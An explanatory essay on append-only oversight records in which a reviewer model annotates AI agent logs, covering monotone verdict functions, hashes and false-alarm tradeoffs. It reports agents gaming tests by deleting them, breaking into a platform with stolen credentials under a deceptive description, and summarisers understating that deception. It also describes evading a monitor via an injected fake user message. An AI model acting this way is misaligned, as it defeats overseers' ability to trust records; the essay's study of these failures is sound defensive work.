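# Append-only evidence rules for adding model judgment to oversight records

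## The record, the reviewer and the rule

An oversight record is a stored set of entries that people or programs use to judge what an AI system did. Organisations keep these records for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a code editor or a payment service. Increasingly, they also ask a second AI model, the reviewer, to read the record and comment on it. Under an append-only evidence rule, the reviewer can add entries but cannot change or remove anything that a fixed program or a person has already written.

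*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what such a record is for. A company's agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it, and the next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The company needs to know what happened, whether it complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. A record can contain both the database query and the email and still not show whether the agent complied, for instance if it omits that a policy check blocked an earlier draft and the agent then tried again with different content.

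Most of the raw material for an oversight record comes from logs, the files that software writes as it runs. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, define agent logs as semi-structured execution records, in which timestamps and model names have a fixed form and messages are free text. They reviewed 90 studies and warn that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. An oversight record adds what people and reviewers say about the logs.

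### Three kinds of entry and an invented case

Each entry has an author, a time and content, and its kind depends on the author. A rule entry comes from a fixed program that uses no model judgment, such as a script that writes a line whenever a file disappears from a certain folder. In a human entry, a person records an observation or a decision. In an annotation, a model comments on other entries or points to them.

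In an invented example, a software company tells its coding agent, "Get the refund tests passing again and clean up what we no longer need." (Tests are small programs that check whether the main program works.) The agent deletes the file test_refunds.py, so there are no refund tests left to fail. Within the hour, the record holds three entries.

| Entry | Time | Author | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
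| 1 | 14:02 | File-watching program | Rule entry | Agent deleted test_refunds.py |
| 2 | 14:40 | Engineer on the payments team | Human entry | "These tests were failing this morning. I can't find a replacement for them." |
| 3 | 14:41 | Reviewer model | Annotation | "The deletion was requested in the task." |

Entry 3 is not an obvious lie, because the instruction asked for a clean-up and someone could stretch "what we no longer need" to cover a failing test. Most engineers would probably not read it that way, since the company still gives refunds.

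A verdict function is the procedure that turns all the entries about a case into an outcome. The company uses three outcomes: clear (the change may go into the product), review (a person has to look at it first) and block (the change may not go in). With only entries 1 and 2, the verdict is review.

Overwriting a stored entry replaces its earlier content, which is then lost. A reviewer able to overwrite entries could change entry 1 to "Agent removed an obsolete test file on request". The new sentence might be an honest attempt at a better description, but later readers could not tell that the file-watching program had detected only a deletion and that a model had added the words "obsolete" and "on request".

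### Why a model reads the record at all

One reason to add model judgment is the volume of material to review. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI working out how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reports their findings. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a fragment of text roughly the size of a short word). They delegated most of the reading to AI agents, which cost around $400,000 in computing credits, and judged that the work would have been completely infeasible in the time without this help.

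The problem starts well below that size, which few records reach. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and several partners, describes reading every transcript in a large dataset as impractical.

The other reason to use a model is that many questions about an agent's conduct depend on meaning. Volume alone would not require one, because fixed programs can read any amount of text with little compute. Dubois and colleagues first tried a keyword search when a model scored unexpectedly low on a set of hacking exercises. In some transcripts the model seemed to be declining the work, so they searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases, but reading by hand revealed clear refusals that contained no obvious keyword. The team then moved to a model-based scanner that sorted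 transcripts into four grades of refusal.

*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) uses two compliance obligations to show what code can and cannot settle. A few lines of code can settle whether "logs are retained for twenty-four months", but no amount of code can settle whether "the disclosure is adequate". Likewise, in the invented case, code can settle whether the agent deleted the file but not whether anyone asked for the deletion.

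Questions that need judgment are easy to mistake for ones that a fixed check can settle. Rhodes asked four models to sort rules into these two kinds. On the rules of a working AI agent, all four leaned towards trusting the fixed check. Of the conditions that needed judgment, Claude Opus wrongly called 29% checkable and GPT-4o 71%. There were only 24 such conditions, and a model had supplied the reference labels, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The four models are also old, though a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added later did worse, at 92%. Rhodes thinks rules for agents look mechanical because they name fields such as customer_consent_logged. A field called deletion_requested would invite the same mistake. A program can confirm that the field contains "yes", but if a model put the "yes" there, the program has confirmed only that the model gave its opinion. Rhodes's remedy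 accepts a fixed check only if, among other things, it reads fields that the agent cannot write.

### Why the reviewer's judgment stays separate

A model reviewer can miss problems that people find. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compares a deployed model judge with people who read the same conversations, in which customers talk to an agent that takes orders for food and drink brands in South-East Asia. In one batch, the judge caught 2 of the 9 problem patterns that the human readers identified. In another batch, which had 100 rounds, it flagged nothing, while the human readers confirmed 23 distinct defects. This is one judge in one business, and the catch rate elsewhere could be much better. Still, an organisation that had kept only the judge's verdicts and thrown away the conversations could not have learned about those 23 defects.

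Dubois and colleagues have seen model-based scanners report material that a transcript plainly lacks. They advise making the scanner cite the relevant lines, which reduces these false reports and lets a person check any that remain.

The METR investigation describes a real case similar to entry 3. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, under an innocuous description. The AI agent that summarised this episode for the researchers did not make clear that it was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked a second AI agent about the episode, it replied that the first summary may have made it sound too concerning, because the agent proposing the change had approval from "the board". This was a message board where the other misbehaving agents were talking to each other. METR found no specific evidence that either summariser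 had understated the deception on purpose, though it could not rule out that its AI-written analysis was deliberately misleading. METR complained more generally that the model doing the reading often adopted the perspective of whichever agent it was reading about; a reviewer that does this will tend to conclude that deletions were requested.

Delegating the analysis to agents did not solve the reading problem either. METR's agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the researchers had to defer to them to a substantial extent.

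*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, warns that a model auditing another model produces one more of what auditors call a "management representation", a statement that rests on the speaker's word, unless its conclusions rest on records. The survey proposes that deterministic software make the records. The model can read them but not alter them, and it sorts cases, reconstructs timelines and drafts findings, each with the identifiers of the records behind it. A person signs off, and the system should direct that person to the cited records instead of the model's summary. Nobody has yet tested the design as a whole. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, also a conceptual work, reaches much the same conclusion and treats an audit agent's finding as a claim that needs the same scrutiny as the records it evaluates.

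An annotation can be right when a rule entry is wrong. If the agent had only moved test_refunds.py to another folder, a crude file-watching program would still have reported a deletion, and a reviewer that pointed this out would have been more accurate. Keeping the two separate lets a reader see which source each sentence came from and go back to entry 1 when entry 3 looks doubtful.

### Three promises that sound like one

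Suppose a vendor sells the company an "append-only review log". A buyer could reasonably take that phrase to promise any of the following:

1. Old entries stay in storage.
2. An annotation cannot soften the verdict.
3. Readers still notice the old entries.

An append-only rule provides the first, but the other two depend on software and people outside the storage system. The invented case shows how both can fail even when the storage works correctly.

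At 14:41 the reviewer adds entry 3. Entries 1 and 2 remain unchanged, so an auditor who arrives a month later will find every entry in place. But the verdict function reads only the newest entry, because its programmer assumed that entry would be the best informed. It returned "review" a minute earlier and now returns "clear". The company's dashboard shows the newest entry in full and puts the others behind a link labelled "2 earlier entries". The manager in charge of the release sees a green mark and the sentence "The deletion was requested in the task", and lets the change through.

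The company might first repair the verdict function by making it monotone, so that an added annotation can make the verdict stricter but never more lenient. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a working system with a similar ordering. The system improves the written instructions of other AI systems, and it keeps a model judge for questions that no mechanical rule can answer, such as whether a proposed instruction generalises or merely fits an example. A mechanical rejection always overrides the judge's approval.

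With that repair, the deletion stays at review, and a person has to decide. But that person might open the same dashboard, read the same sentence at the top, skip the link, and write a human entry that clears the case. The annotation would then have softened the outcome by influencing its reader, even though no component broke a rule. How often real readers do this is an empirical question. The survey of trading agents builds its sign-off step around this risk, citing automation bias, the tendency of people to go along with what a machine suggests.

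Fixing only the dashboard does not work either. Even if it displays all three entries prominently, a change can be merged without anyone looking at the screen if the old verdict function still returns "clear" and another program merges cleared changes automatically. Both later promises depend on the first, because if a reviewer could delete entry 1, the verdict function could not use it and readers could not see it.

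The US rule on electronic records in drug regulation, as published in the eCFR (the online edition of the federal regulations), requires secure, time-stamped audit trails and adds: "Record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information." Obscuring is broader than deleting. Read literally, the sentence could cover an old value that remains in the database but that ordinary users would never find on screen, though an inspector might not interpret it so broadly.

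### What a hash and a signature do

Unlike the other two promises, the promise that old entries stay in storage can be checked with the help of mathematics. The two basic tools are cryptographic hashes and digital signatures.

A hash function computes a string of fixed length from data of any length. SHA-256, a common choice, always yields 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same data always gives the same string. NIST's *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, lists two further properties. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from a given string to data that would produce it, or find two different pieces of data that produce the same string. The string therefore serves as a fingerprint of the data. If the company computes the hash of entry 1 at 14:02 and someone later changes "deleted" to "moved", recomputing the hash will give a different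 string, which reveals the change.

A hash reveals a change to an entry only to someone who still has the original hash. A person who can edit both the entry and its stored hash can hide the change by computing a new hash. Organisations therefore keep hashes where the editor cannot reach them, or compute each entry's hash partly from the previous entry's hash, which makes a hash chain.

A digital signature also links data to its signer. The signer holds a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the data to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the data. According to NIST's glossary entry *digital signature*, a signature protects authenticity and integrity and prevents the signer from later denying it, but does not keep the content confidential. If the engineer signs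 entry 2, a colleague can verify months later that the holder of the engineer's key signed those exact words.

Both tools check the text of an entry and where it came from. Brömme writes that, for a record of a human approval, a hash lodged with an outside service can support the claim that the record still matches what the organisation committed to at the time, but cannot establish that the approval was legally valid or that the person understood the consequences. The same limit applies to the reviewer's annotation. Suppose the reviewer's software signs entry 3, the company stores its hash with an outside party, and both checks pass a year later. The company can then be confident that the sentence "The deletion was requested in the task" came from the holder of the reviewer's key and that nobody has altered it since. But it knows no more than it did at 14:41 about whether anyone requested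 the deletion.

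## Setting what a model's entry can do to the verdict

In the refund case, the reviewer's annotation changed the verdict from "review" to "clear" without altering any stored entry. To prevent this, the company has to restrict the verdict function as well as the storage.

### A verdict that annotations can only tighten

Let S be the set of entries about a case, which under append-only storage can only grow, and let V be the verdict function, with its outcomes in the order clear < review < block. V is monotone if, for every set S and every annotation a,

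V(S ∪ {a}) ≥ V(S).

The inequality applies only to annotations. If the engineer finds that newer tests cover refunds, a human entry recording this can still clear the case.

Monotonicity alone is too weak, because a function that always returned "clear" would satisfy it. The company also has to decide what outcome the rule entries and human entries produce without any annotations. Call that outcome F. If each annotation proposes an outcome g(a), a verdict function that respects both requirements is

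V = max(F, g(a₁), g(a₂), …),

where max picks the strictest outcome. In the refund case F is review, because an agent deleted a test file and no person has cleared the deletion. The reviewer proposes clear, and the stricter of the two is still review. If the reviewer had proposed block, the verdict would be block. However many annotations arrive, the verdict never falls below F.

*One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) proves a similar result for gates, which are fixed checks that run before an agent's action takes effect. It orders five responses from admit to block and applies the strictest one that any gate returns. Adding a gate therefore never makes the outcome more permissive, and reordering or repeating gates doesn't change it. Access-control systems used this idea long before AI agents existed, in the form of a "deny-overrides" rule, under which one applicable denial overrides any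 number of permissions.

The middle outcome, review, also matters. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), which describes a rule-based control system for companies' agents, argues that a yes-or-no system confuses "safe to execute" with "cannot safely decide automatically". When the developers removed the review step from their system, it let unsafe actions through. They also compared their system with a language model, which turned three consensus denials into reviews. Under the max rule, a model's "review" would have left those denials in place.

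Asking a model about each rule separately and combining its answers in code has an advantage over asking for a single verdict under all the rules, because the code combines the answers the same way every time. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that judge models' verdicts when they applied a full set of rules were inconsistent with their verdicts when they applied the same rules one at a time. This does not establish which method is more accurate.

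### How an average clears a flagged case

Many systems combine scores instead of outcomes. Suppose the file-watching program gives the deletion a risk score of 0.9, the reviewer gives it 0.1, and the company flags anything at 0.6 or above. The mean is 0.5, which clears the case. Adding the reviewer's annotation lowered the result from 0.9, so the mean is not monotone. Even if the program had given the deletion 1.0, the mean would have been 0.55, still too low to flag. Taking the maximum instead gives 0.9 and keeps the case flagged.

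A threshold lower than 0.6 might fix the problem, and *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) works out when it would. Suppose each risk signal is either 0 or 1, has a positive weight, and sometimes fires alone. A weighted sum then agrees with separate hard gates on every case exactly when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. In a mean of two scores, each weight is 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 catches a signal that fires alone, but 0.6 misses it.

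This repair, though, depends on having only two scores, each yes or no. Adding a third score to the mean would reduce each score's weight from a half to a third, making the threshold of 0.5 too high again. With graded scores, a rule score of 0.9 and a model score of 0.05 average 0.475, which falls below even the lower threshold, so the case is cleared.

Zabolotnii found the same flaw in a vendor's introductory documentation. The example quarantines a message when a weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be asking for someone's credentials scores only 0.38 from that probability alone, which is too low for quarantine or for the review band below it. Zabolotnii also built 174 test cases in which a coding agent proposes to write a file. With published example weights and threshold, the score rule admitted 56 of the 63 changes it should have blocked. After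 tuning in hindsight, it gave the same result as the hard gates in every case.

A model's score can also be easy to lower. In a research deployment that Zabolotnii cites, the system halts any tool call that a model monitor scores at 3 out of 10 or higher. When the developers' testers added a fake user message, the mean score of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7. In 12 of 30 runs the score dropped below 3, so the system would not have halted the call. If a fixed rule had also flagged the action, taking the maximum of the two results would have kept the flag.

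The company's original verdict function is a more extreme version of the average, because it gives the newest entry a weight of 1 and every earlier entry a weight of 0.

### Silence, and annotations that feed the rules

A reviewer can also fail to answer. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes a payment system that chooses between release, hold and block, and applies the strictest verdict. If the model gives no answer or an unreadable one, the program counts that as hold. This is easy to get wrong. One system at a hackathon recorded "yes" when it could not reach the judge, and another recorded "clean" when it could not parse the reply.

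Their payment system is not, strictly speaking, monotone. A payment starts at hold because the model has not yet returned an answer, and it drops to release if the answer is "release". The model's entry can therefore lift a hold that was only there because the entry was missing. This is a limited concern, since the outcome still cannot fall below what the fixed rules require. Handschuh and colleagues also describe a variant in which a failed call leaves only the rules' verdict. That variant satisfies the inequality, but during an outage cases go through without any model review. A company that wants to satisfy the inequality and still have the model review every case could hold each case until a fixed program records that the review has finished. The content of the annotation then could not lower the verdict.

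Besanson's result holds only if no gate rewrites what another gate reads. In Besanson's example, one gate replaces a faulty unit cost, which changes the order's value, so an earlier check against the spending limit no longer applies to the order that will go out. An oversight record can have the same problem. Suppose the reviewer labels test_refunds.py "obsolete", and the file-watching program ignores obsolete files. The annotation then lowers F, and the guarantee is lost even though the company still takes the maximum at the end. The programs that compute F should therefore read nothing that the reviewer writes.

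### Four levels of authority

How much a reviewer can do to the verdict is a matter of permissions, and the company can grant them separately.

| Permission | Effect of the reviewer's entry | In the refund case | Can the entry itself lower the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | People can read it | Stays at review | No |
| Raise an alarm | Can make the verdict stricter | Could go to block | No |
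| Propose a dismissal | Asks a person to lower the verdict | Stays at review until a person decides | No |
| Count as an approval | Supplies a sign-off that the company requires | Could go to clear | Yes |

A proposed dismissal leaves the verdict function monotone, but it does put the reviewer's argument in front of the person who decides.

GitHub, where many companies store their code, has moved its AI reviewer up this scale. On GitHub, a proposed change is a pull request, and a company can require a set number of approvals before anyone merges it. Until September 2026, reviews from GitHub Copilot were only comments. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* announced an option, in public preview, to count Copilot's approvals toward the required number. The option is off by default. Administrators can control it for an enterprise, an organisation or a single repository,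 and can limit it to certain files. If someone pushes new changes after Copilot approves, the approval lapses, as a person's would.

Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. The assessment does not count towards merging on its own, so it works much like a proposed dismissal.

According to GitHub's documentation, when the option is on, a Copilot approval satisfies the requirement just as a teammate's does. The documentation describes no matching option for Copilot to request changes, the review type a person would use to object. This is backwards for a company that wants a monotone verdict, because the new setting lets the model loosen the outcome but not tighten it. In the refund case, if the company requires one approval, Copilot could supply it, and the remaining tests would pass because the agent deleted the failing ones.

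According to the documentation, Copilot reads a repository's custom review instructions from the branch containing the proposed change, so that people can test new instructions before merging them. An agent proposing a deletion could therefore edit the reviewer's instructions in the same pull request. The company might then lose a useful comment and, if Copilot's approvals are turned on, might also get an approval it should not have.

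A company can keep a person involved in reviewing its most important files. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a setting that requires approvals from a named team for chosen files, so a company could require the payments team to approve changes to the refund tests. The setting became generally available in February, before Copilot could approve anything, so a company relying on it should test that a Copilot approval does not satisfy it.

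### When a model's approval is an extra requirement

An approval from a model need not loosen anything, provided it comes on top of the other requirements and does not replace one of them. PROCTOR, the system for improving other AI systems' instructions that Wahi describes, works this way. One model drafts a patch p to the instructions. Fixed checks then give M(p), which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A second model, the Teacher, grades the patch and gives T(p) in the same way. The acceptance rule has two steps:

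1. Apply the patch only if M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1.
2. Keep it only if the measured pass rate afterwards is at least as high as before.

The fixed checks cap the number of edits and new examples, search for text that tells the target system to read files or run commands, and confirm that the patched instructions still parse and specify the same output format.

Over about fifty iterations, Wahi counted 13 rejections and reversals:

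| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the patch | 6 |
| Patch told the target to read files or run commands | 3 |
| Too many new examples | 2 |
| Placeholder text replaced the grading rubric | 1 |
| System passed a planted test that no honest system could pass | 1 |

The true number of automatic catches may be 12, because Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught the placeholder.

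The six patches that lowered the pass rate had all passed the fixed checks and received the Teacher's approval. One of them cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The Teacher could read a patch but could not predict from the text how it would perform.

If PROCTOR had stopped after the first step, it would have kept all six patches. Oversight records often allow no such second step. A company can rerun a test suite to see whether a patch made things worse, but it has no similar test for whether someone authorised a deletion.

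Wahi acknowledges the system's other limits. The Teacher reads text that another model wrote to persuade it. After a rejection, the drafting model gets up to three attempts and retains the earlier objections, so a patch that succeeds on the third attempt may be better or may just suit this Teacher. The two example-cap rejections seem to have happened because the drafting model's instructions allowed three new examples while the check allowed one. All the models came from one family, and most test suites had fewer than 20 cases. Because this is a field report, the 13 events show that the gates fired but not how the system would have done without them.

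### Fixed gates in financial decisions

de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, do have a comparison. They gave a model, Llama 3.1 70B, 300 synthetic banking cases and a written policy, and asked it to approve, approve with conditions, escalate, defer or decline each one. They then ran the same cases with fixed gates and three other controls outside the model. One gate declines a case if its risk score is above 0.9 and it has a sanctions flag; another defers a case if too much information is missing. The gates decided about a third of the cases.

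With only the written policy, 27.3% of the model's deferrals were empty, lacking specific details or a real explanation. In a typical one, the model asked for further review "due to the complexity of the situation". With the gates and other controls, the share fell to 7.4%. The quality of decisions also improved, with the Matthews correlation coefficient (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance) rising from 0.43 to 0.88.

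These gains look better than they are. Every deferral from a gate scored perfectly by construction, because its template names the threshold and what would resolve the case. The deferrals that the model still wrote itself were no better, and about 41% of them were empty. In the baseline condition, the drop in empty deferrals was not statistically significant. The correct answers also came from a fixed scoring rule that uses risk thresholds and flags much as the gates do, so one would expect the gates to match them. The experiment supports taking clear-cut cases away from the model, but it gives little reason to think that the model writes better explanations for the rest.

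Good explanations also did not guarantee good decisions. When the researchers removed information from the cases, the gated system still produced few empty deferrals (8.8%), but its decision score fell to 0.29.

The gates have a design flaw because the system takes the outcome of the first gate that matches, even when a later one is stricter. For example, a case might have an insider flag, a sanctions flag and a risk score of 0.65. In the order that the paper lists the gates, the insider gate comes first and escalates the case, although a later gate would have declined it for having two severe flags. Taking the strictest outcome of all the matching gates would decline the case whatever the order.

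### Judges that rule against their own evidence

A reviewer who has set out the evidence on both sides may still reach a conclusion that doesn't reflect it. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested something close to this with models that check factual claims. The models could answer that the evidence supports a claim, refutes it, conflicts or is insufficient. On 150 claims whose evidence the dataset labels as conflicting, four recent models picked a side 21% to 48% of the time, even though their instructions explicitly told them not to and included three worked examples.

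Xu then had each model list the evidence for and against a claim, then give a verdict with that list in its context. Three of the four models chose a side less often, but when they did, they had often listed evidence against the side they chose.

| Model | Times it picked a side on a conflicting claim | Times it had itself listed evidence for the other side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27 | 18 |
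| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 | 23 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58 | 27 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 37 | 13 |

There was usually more than one item of counterevidence, with a median of two. Still, the label "conflicting" comes from the dataset, and Xu planned an independent human check but did not complete it. In a trial round on 20 claims, there was no claim for which both reviewers judged that the conflict should stand. Some of the models' one-sided verdicts may therefore have been reasonable.

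In an earlier panel of three models, average confidence was 0.90 when the panel wrongly picked a side on a conflicting claim and 0.93 when it picked the right side on a one-sided claim, so a confidence threshold would do little to separate the two. In 13 of 27 such errors, one model had declined to pick a side and the other two outvoted it. Calling a claim conflicting whenever any one model did so cut these errors from 18.7% to 10% of the conflicting claims, but it also cut accuracy on the one-sided claims from 78% to 67%.

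For an oversight record, this suggests storing the reviewer's list separately from its conclusion and having the verdict function read the list. In the refund case, the reviewer might list "engineer cannot find a replacement" as evidence against the deletion and still conclude that the task requested it. A fixed program can detect that the list contains counterevidence and keep the case at review. Xu tried a related design where a separate model looked for mixed evidence and could only veto a one-sided verdict. It caught 13 of the panel's 28 errors but also flagged 21% of the claims where the evidence was one-sided. It also would not help when a reviewer leaves the counterevidence out.

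### Choosing which questions a fixed rule can answer

This assumes that F rests on questions that code can settle. Someone has to decide which questions those are, and the errors on agent rules that Rhodes measured are a reason not to leave the choice to a model. Rhodes's other results strengthen the case. The four models agreed almost perfectly on obvious examples, with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is complete agreement), but kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on conditions from the EU AI Act and guidance for US brokers.

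The models also erred in different directions. On the regulatory text, Llama wrongly labeled 37% of the judgment questions as checkable, while GPT-4o wrongly sent 74% of the checkable ones to a judge. GPT-4o was the least cautious of the four models on the agent's rules, though it looked cautious on the regulatory text, so a company could not have known in advance which model to trust.

Two natural fixes work only partly. Accepting a condition as checkable only when all four models agree was right 97% of the time on regulatory text but only 83% on the agent's rules, where the models made the same mistakes. Giving the models more detailed instructions made them agree more often on the regulatory text, but the new agreement was correct only 58% of the time, compared with 89% for agreement reached without them.

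At the last step, Rhodes's own remedy tests the check itself and ignores the models' opinions. The check must read only fields that the agent cannot write, change its result when those fields change, and keep the same result when someone rewords the record. On the agent's rules, this remedy mistakenly accepted 3 judgment questions, compared with 7 for unanimous agreement. But it also accepted far fewer conditions overall, so its precision was only slightly higher, at 85%. A check can also pass every test while covering only one of the three duties in a rule.

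A company with a few dozen rules of its own can avoid most of this by having people sort them once. Splitting each rule first helps. Rhodes gives the example of a duty to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can count the days, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgment. The company in the refund case could likewise set the verdict to review whenever code finds that an agent deleted a test file, and leave the rest to a person.

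### Fixed rules catch only what they list

The people who write fixed rules cannot foresee every case. If the agent had emptied test_refunds.py instead of deleting it, the file-watching program would have written nothing, and F would be clear. Wahi concedes that PROCTOR has this weakness, since its search for dangerous instructions matches only known phrasings. Zabolotnii measured the problem with 124 new cases, written by a model from another vendor that had not seen the gates. The gates admitted 35 of the 79 harmful changes among them.

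This is a good objection to using fixed rules alone, but a much weaker one to a monotone verdict, because the reviewer can still raise an alarm about anything, including an emptied file that no rule mentions. The reviewer loses only the power to lower a verdict, which would not have caught any of the 35 changes. Zabolotnii found that the tuned score rule also missed 35, since no way of combining signals helps when no signal fires. If the reviewer also misses the problem or does not report it, the case still clears.

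Cases are harder when a fixed rule fires wrongly. If the agent had only moved the file, the reviewer could be right about that but still couldn't clear the case, so a person would have to spend time on it. Handschuh and colleagues recommend the strictest-verdict rule only where a wrongly strict outcome does much less harm than a wrongly lenient one, and where a held case goes on to a person or a later step. A delayed code change usually meets both conditions. They give a withheld emergency call as a counterexample, because waiting for a person could itself cause harm.

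## What an add-only reviewer catches and what its false alarms cost

An add-only reviewer can raise alarms but not dismiss them. Its value depends on how often it catches harmful actions that the fixed rules miss, and on how many harmless actions it flags. Even a very accurate reviewer would add nothing if it missed the same harmful actions as the rules.

### Whether rules and models miss the same actions

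Companies often stack several checks on the assumption that they fail independently. In that case, two checks that each miss 10% of harmful actions together miss only 1%. Yang (2026) tested this assumption in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, using 1,119 labelled agent actions. According to the labels, a check should block 560 of them, allow 379 and warn about the other 180.

The rules in the test were 174 regular expressions, patterns that a program looks for in the text of an action. Four models, one recorded as GPT-5.5 and three from Anthropic's Claude family, judged the same actions. Both the rules and the models labeled each action allow, warn, block or review.

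Yang counted misses in two ways, because a review stops a harmful action only if someone acts on it. Under the primary definition, a check misses a harmful action if it returns allow or warn. The strict definition also counts review as a miss. GPT-5.5 returned review on 47 of the 560 harmful actions, so its miss rate is 1.4% under the primary definition and 9.8% under the strict one. The primary definition fits the refund case, provided that a person looks at each change held for review. The figures below use the primary definition unless noted.

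The rules missed 75 harmful actions (13.4%) and Claude Opus missed 59 (10.5%), but only 7 actions (1.3%) were missed by both, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Claude Haiku also missed 59, and Opus missed 29 of those (5.2% of all harmful actions), compared with the 1.1% expected from independent errors. Opus therefore caught 68 of the 75 actions that the rules missed, but only 30 of the 59 that Haiku missed.

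Choosing the second model from another vendor helped little. A DeepSeek judge shared about as many misses with the Claude models as the Claude models shared with one another. Some of this overlap may come from actions that are hard for any model, but Yang could not establish how much, and estimates ranged from 32% to 62%.

### Counting equivalent layers

Yang turns these overlaps into a single number. Let p₁ and p₂ be the miss rates of two checks, let P be the rate at which both miss, and let g = √(p₁p₂) be the geometric mean of the two miss rates. Then

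n = ln P / ln g.

Equivalently, gⁿ = P, so n is the number of independent checks, each with miss rate g, that would together miss as much as the real pair. If the two checks fail independently, P = p₁p₂ = g² and n = 2.

For the rules and Opus, g = √(0.134 × 0.105) ≈ 0.119 and P = 7/560 = 0.0125, so n = −4.38 / −2.13 ≈ 2.06. For Haiku and Opus, g ≈ 0.105 and P = 29/560 ≈ 0.052, so n = −2.96 / −2.25 ≈ 1.32. By this measure, the second model adds about a third of an independent check.

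The excess over 2 means little, since there were 7 shared misses and independent errors would have produced about 8. The 95% interval runs from 1.72 to 2.48. Across all pairs, a rule set and a model together counted as 1.80 to 2.13 layers, and two models counted as 1.21 to 1.57. None of the rule-and-model pairs passed Yang's formal test of independence. The data show no detectable link between the rules' misses and the models', but they are too few to rule one out.

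### When the rules meet unfamiliar actions

Two checks can fail independently even if both are useless, so readers need to consider n alongside the miss rates. The 13.4% makes the rules look better than they are, because their developers had tuned them on one of the three sets of actions and patched them after seeing failures on another. The third set covers areas that the default rules do not target, such as cloud identities and software supply chains. The rules missed 46 of the 87 harmful actions in that set (52.9%). Together with any one of the models, they missed only 1 to 3, so the reviewer helped far more here than on familiar actions.

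However, a model can miss many of the same cases as the rules. Yang also ran the rules and three Claude models on 558 risky code snippets from another research team. Under the strict definition, the rules missed 431 snippets and the models missed between 336 and 407. The misses overlapped much more than on the original actions.

No attacker adapted to the checks in any of these tests. An agent that knows the 174 patterns can write an action that matches none of them, and can include text meant to persuade the model. The 1.3% does not measure how often such an agent would get past both the patterns and the model.

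### How often the alarms are false

In Yang's main run, Claude Sonnet 5 raised false alarms on 4 of the 379 harmless actions (1.1%), Opus on 16 and Haiku on 18 (4.7%). But Sonnet 5 also missed 95 harmful actions. The older Sonnet 4.6 missed only 21 but raised 76 false alarms (20%).

An earlier run, recorded under the same Sonnet 4.6 version, raised only 6 false alarms. The two runs differed in how Yang presented the actions to the model, so a company has to measure the false-alarm rate in its own setup. It also has to check which model answered, because the service switched from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 on 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of those the only sign was a field naming the model that served the request.

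The rules raised 17 false alarms on the 246 harmless actions for which Yang reports a figure. Each of the four main models raised at most one of the same false alarms, so nearly all of a reviewer's false alarms would add to the rules' total.

*AgentTrust* (2026), Yang's earlier report on the same rule engine, tested an add-only combination. If the rules returned block, that verdict stood. Otherwise the system queried the model DeepSeek-V3 and took the stricter of the two verdicts.

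On the larger of two benchmarks, misses fell from 6.4% to 0.3% (21 more catches), while false alarms rose from 2.1% to 4.8% (5 more false alarms). On the smaller one, misses fell from 5.4% to 0.8% (6 more catches), while false alarms rose from 2.3% to 9.0% (9 more false alarms). The model tended to object to routine commands, such as copying files to a staging server, because it had no information about what the company permitted.

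Overall accuracy fell on both benchmarks, from 95.4% to 90.5% on the larger one. Five extra false alarms are too few to explain that drop, so most of it must come from actions that deserved only a warning and now got a stricter verdict. This is another drawback of always taking the maximum.

### Ten thousand actions, ten of them harmful

Those ratios of false alarms to harmful actions caught look favorable partly because the larger benchmark contains more harmful actions than harmless ones. An ordinary agent's record would usually contain very few harmful actions.

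Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. Take Yang's miss rates for the rules and Opus, and assume that the rules flag 1% of harmless actions and the model flags 3%, independently of each other. The rules alone catch 10 × (1 − 0.134) ≈ 8.7 harmful actions. Adding the model raises this to 10 × (1 − 0.0125) ≈ 9.9, or about 1.2 more. The rules flag about 100 of the 9,990 harmless actions, and the model flags 3% of the remaining 9,890, adding about 297 false alarms. The model therefore adds about 245 false alarms for each extra harmful action caught.

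The same assumptions give the results for a model that can dismiss the rules' alarms, if it dismisses every alarm it would not have raised itself.

| What the model can do | Harmful actions caught, of 10 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (rules alone) | 8.7 | 100 |
| Add alarms | 9.9 | 397 |
| Dismiss the rules' alarms | 7.7 | 3 |
| Add and dismiss | 8.9 | 300 |

A model that can only dismiss flags removes 97 false alarms but loses about one harmful action that the rules had caught. A model that can both add and dismiss flags catches barely more than the rules alone and raises three times as many false alarms.

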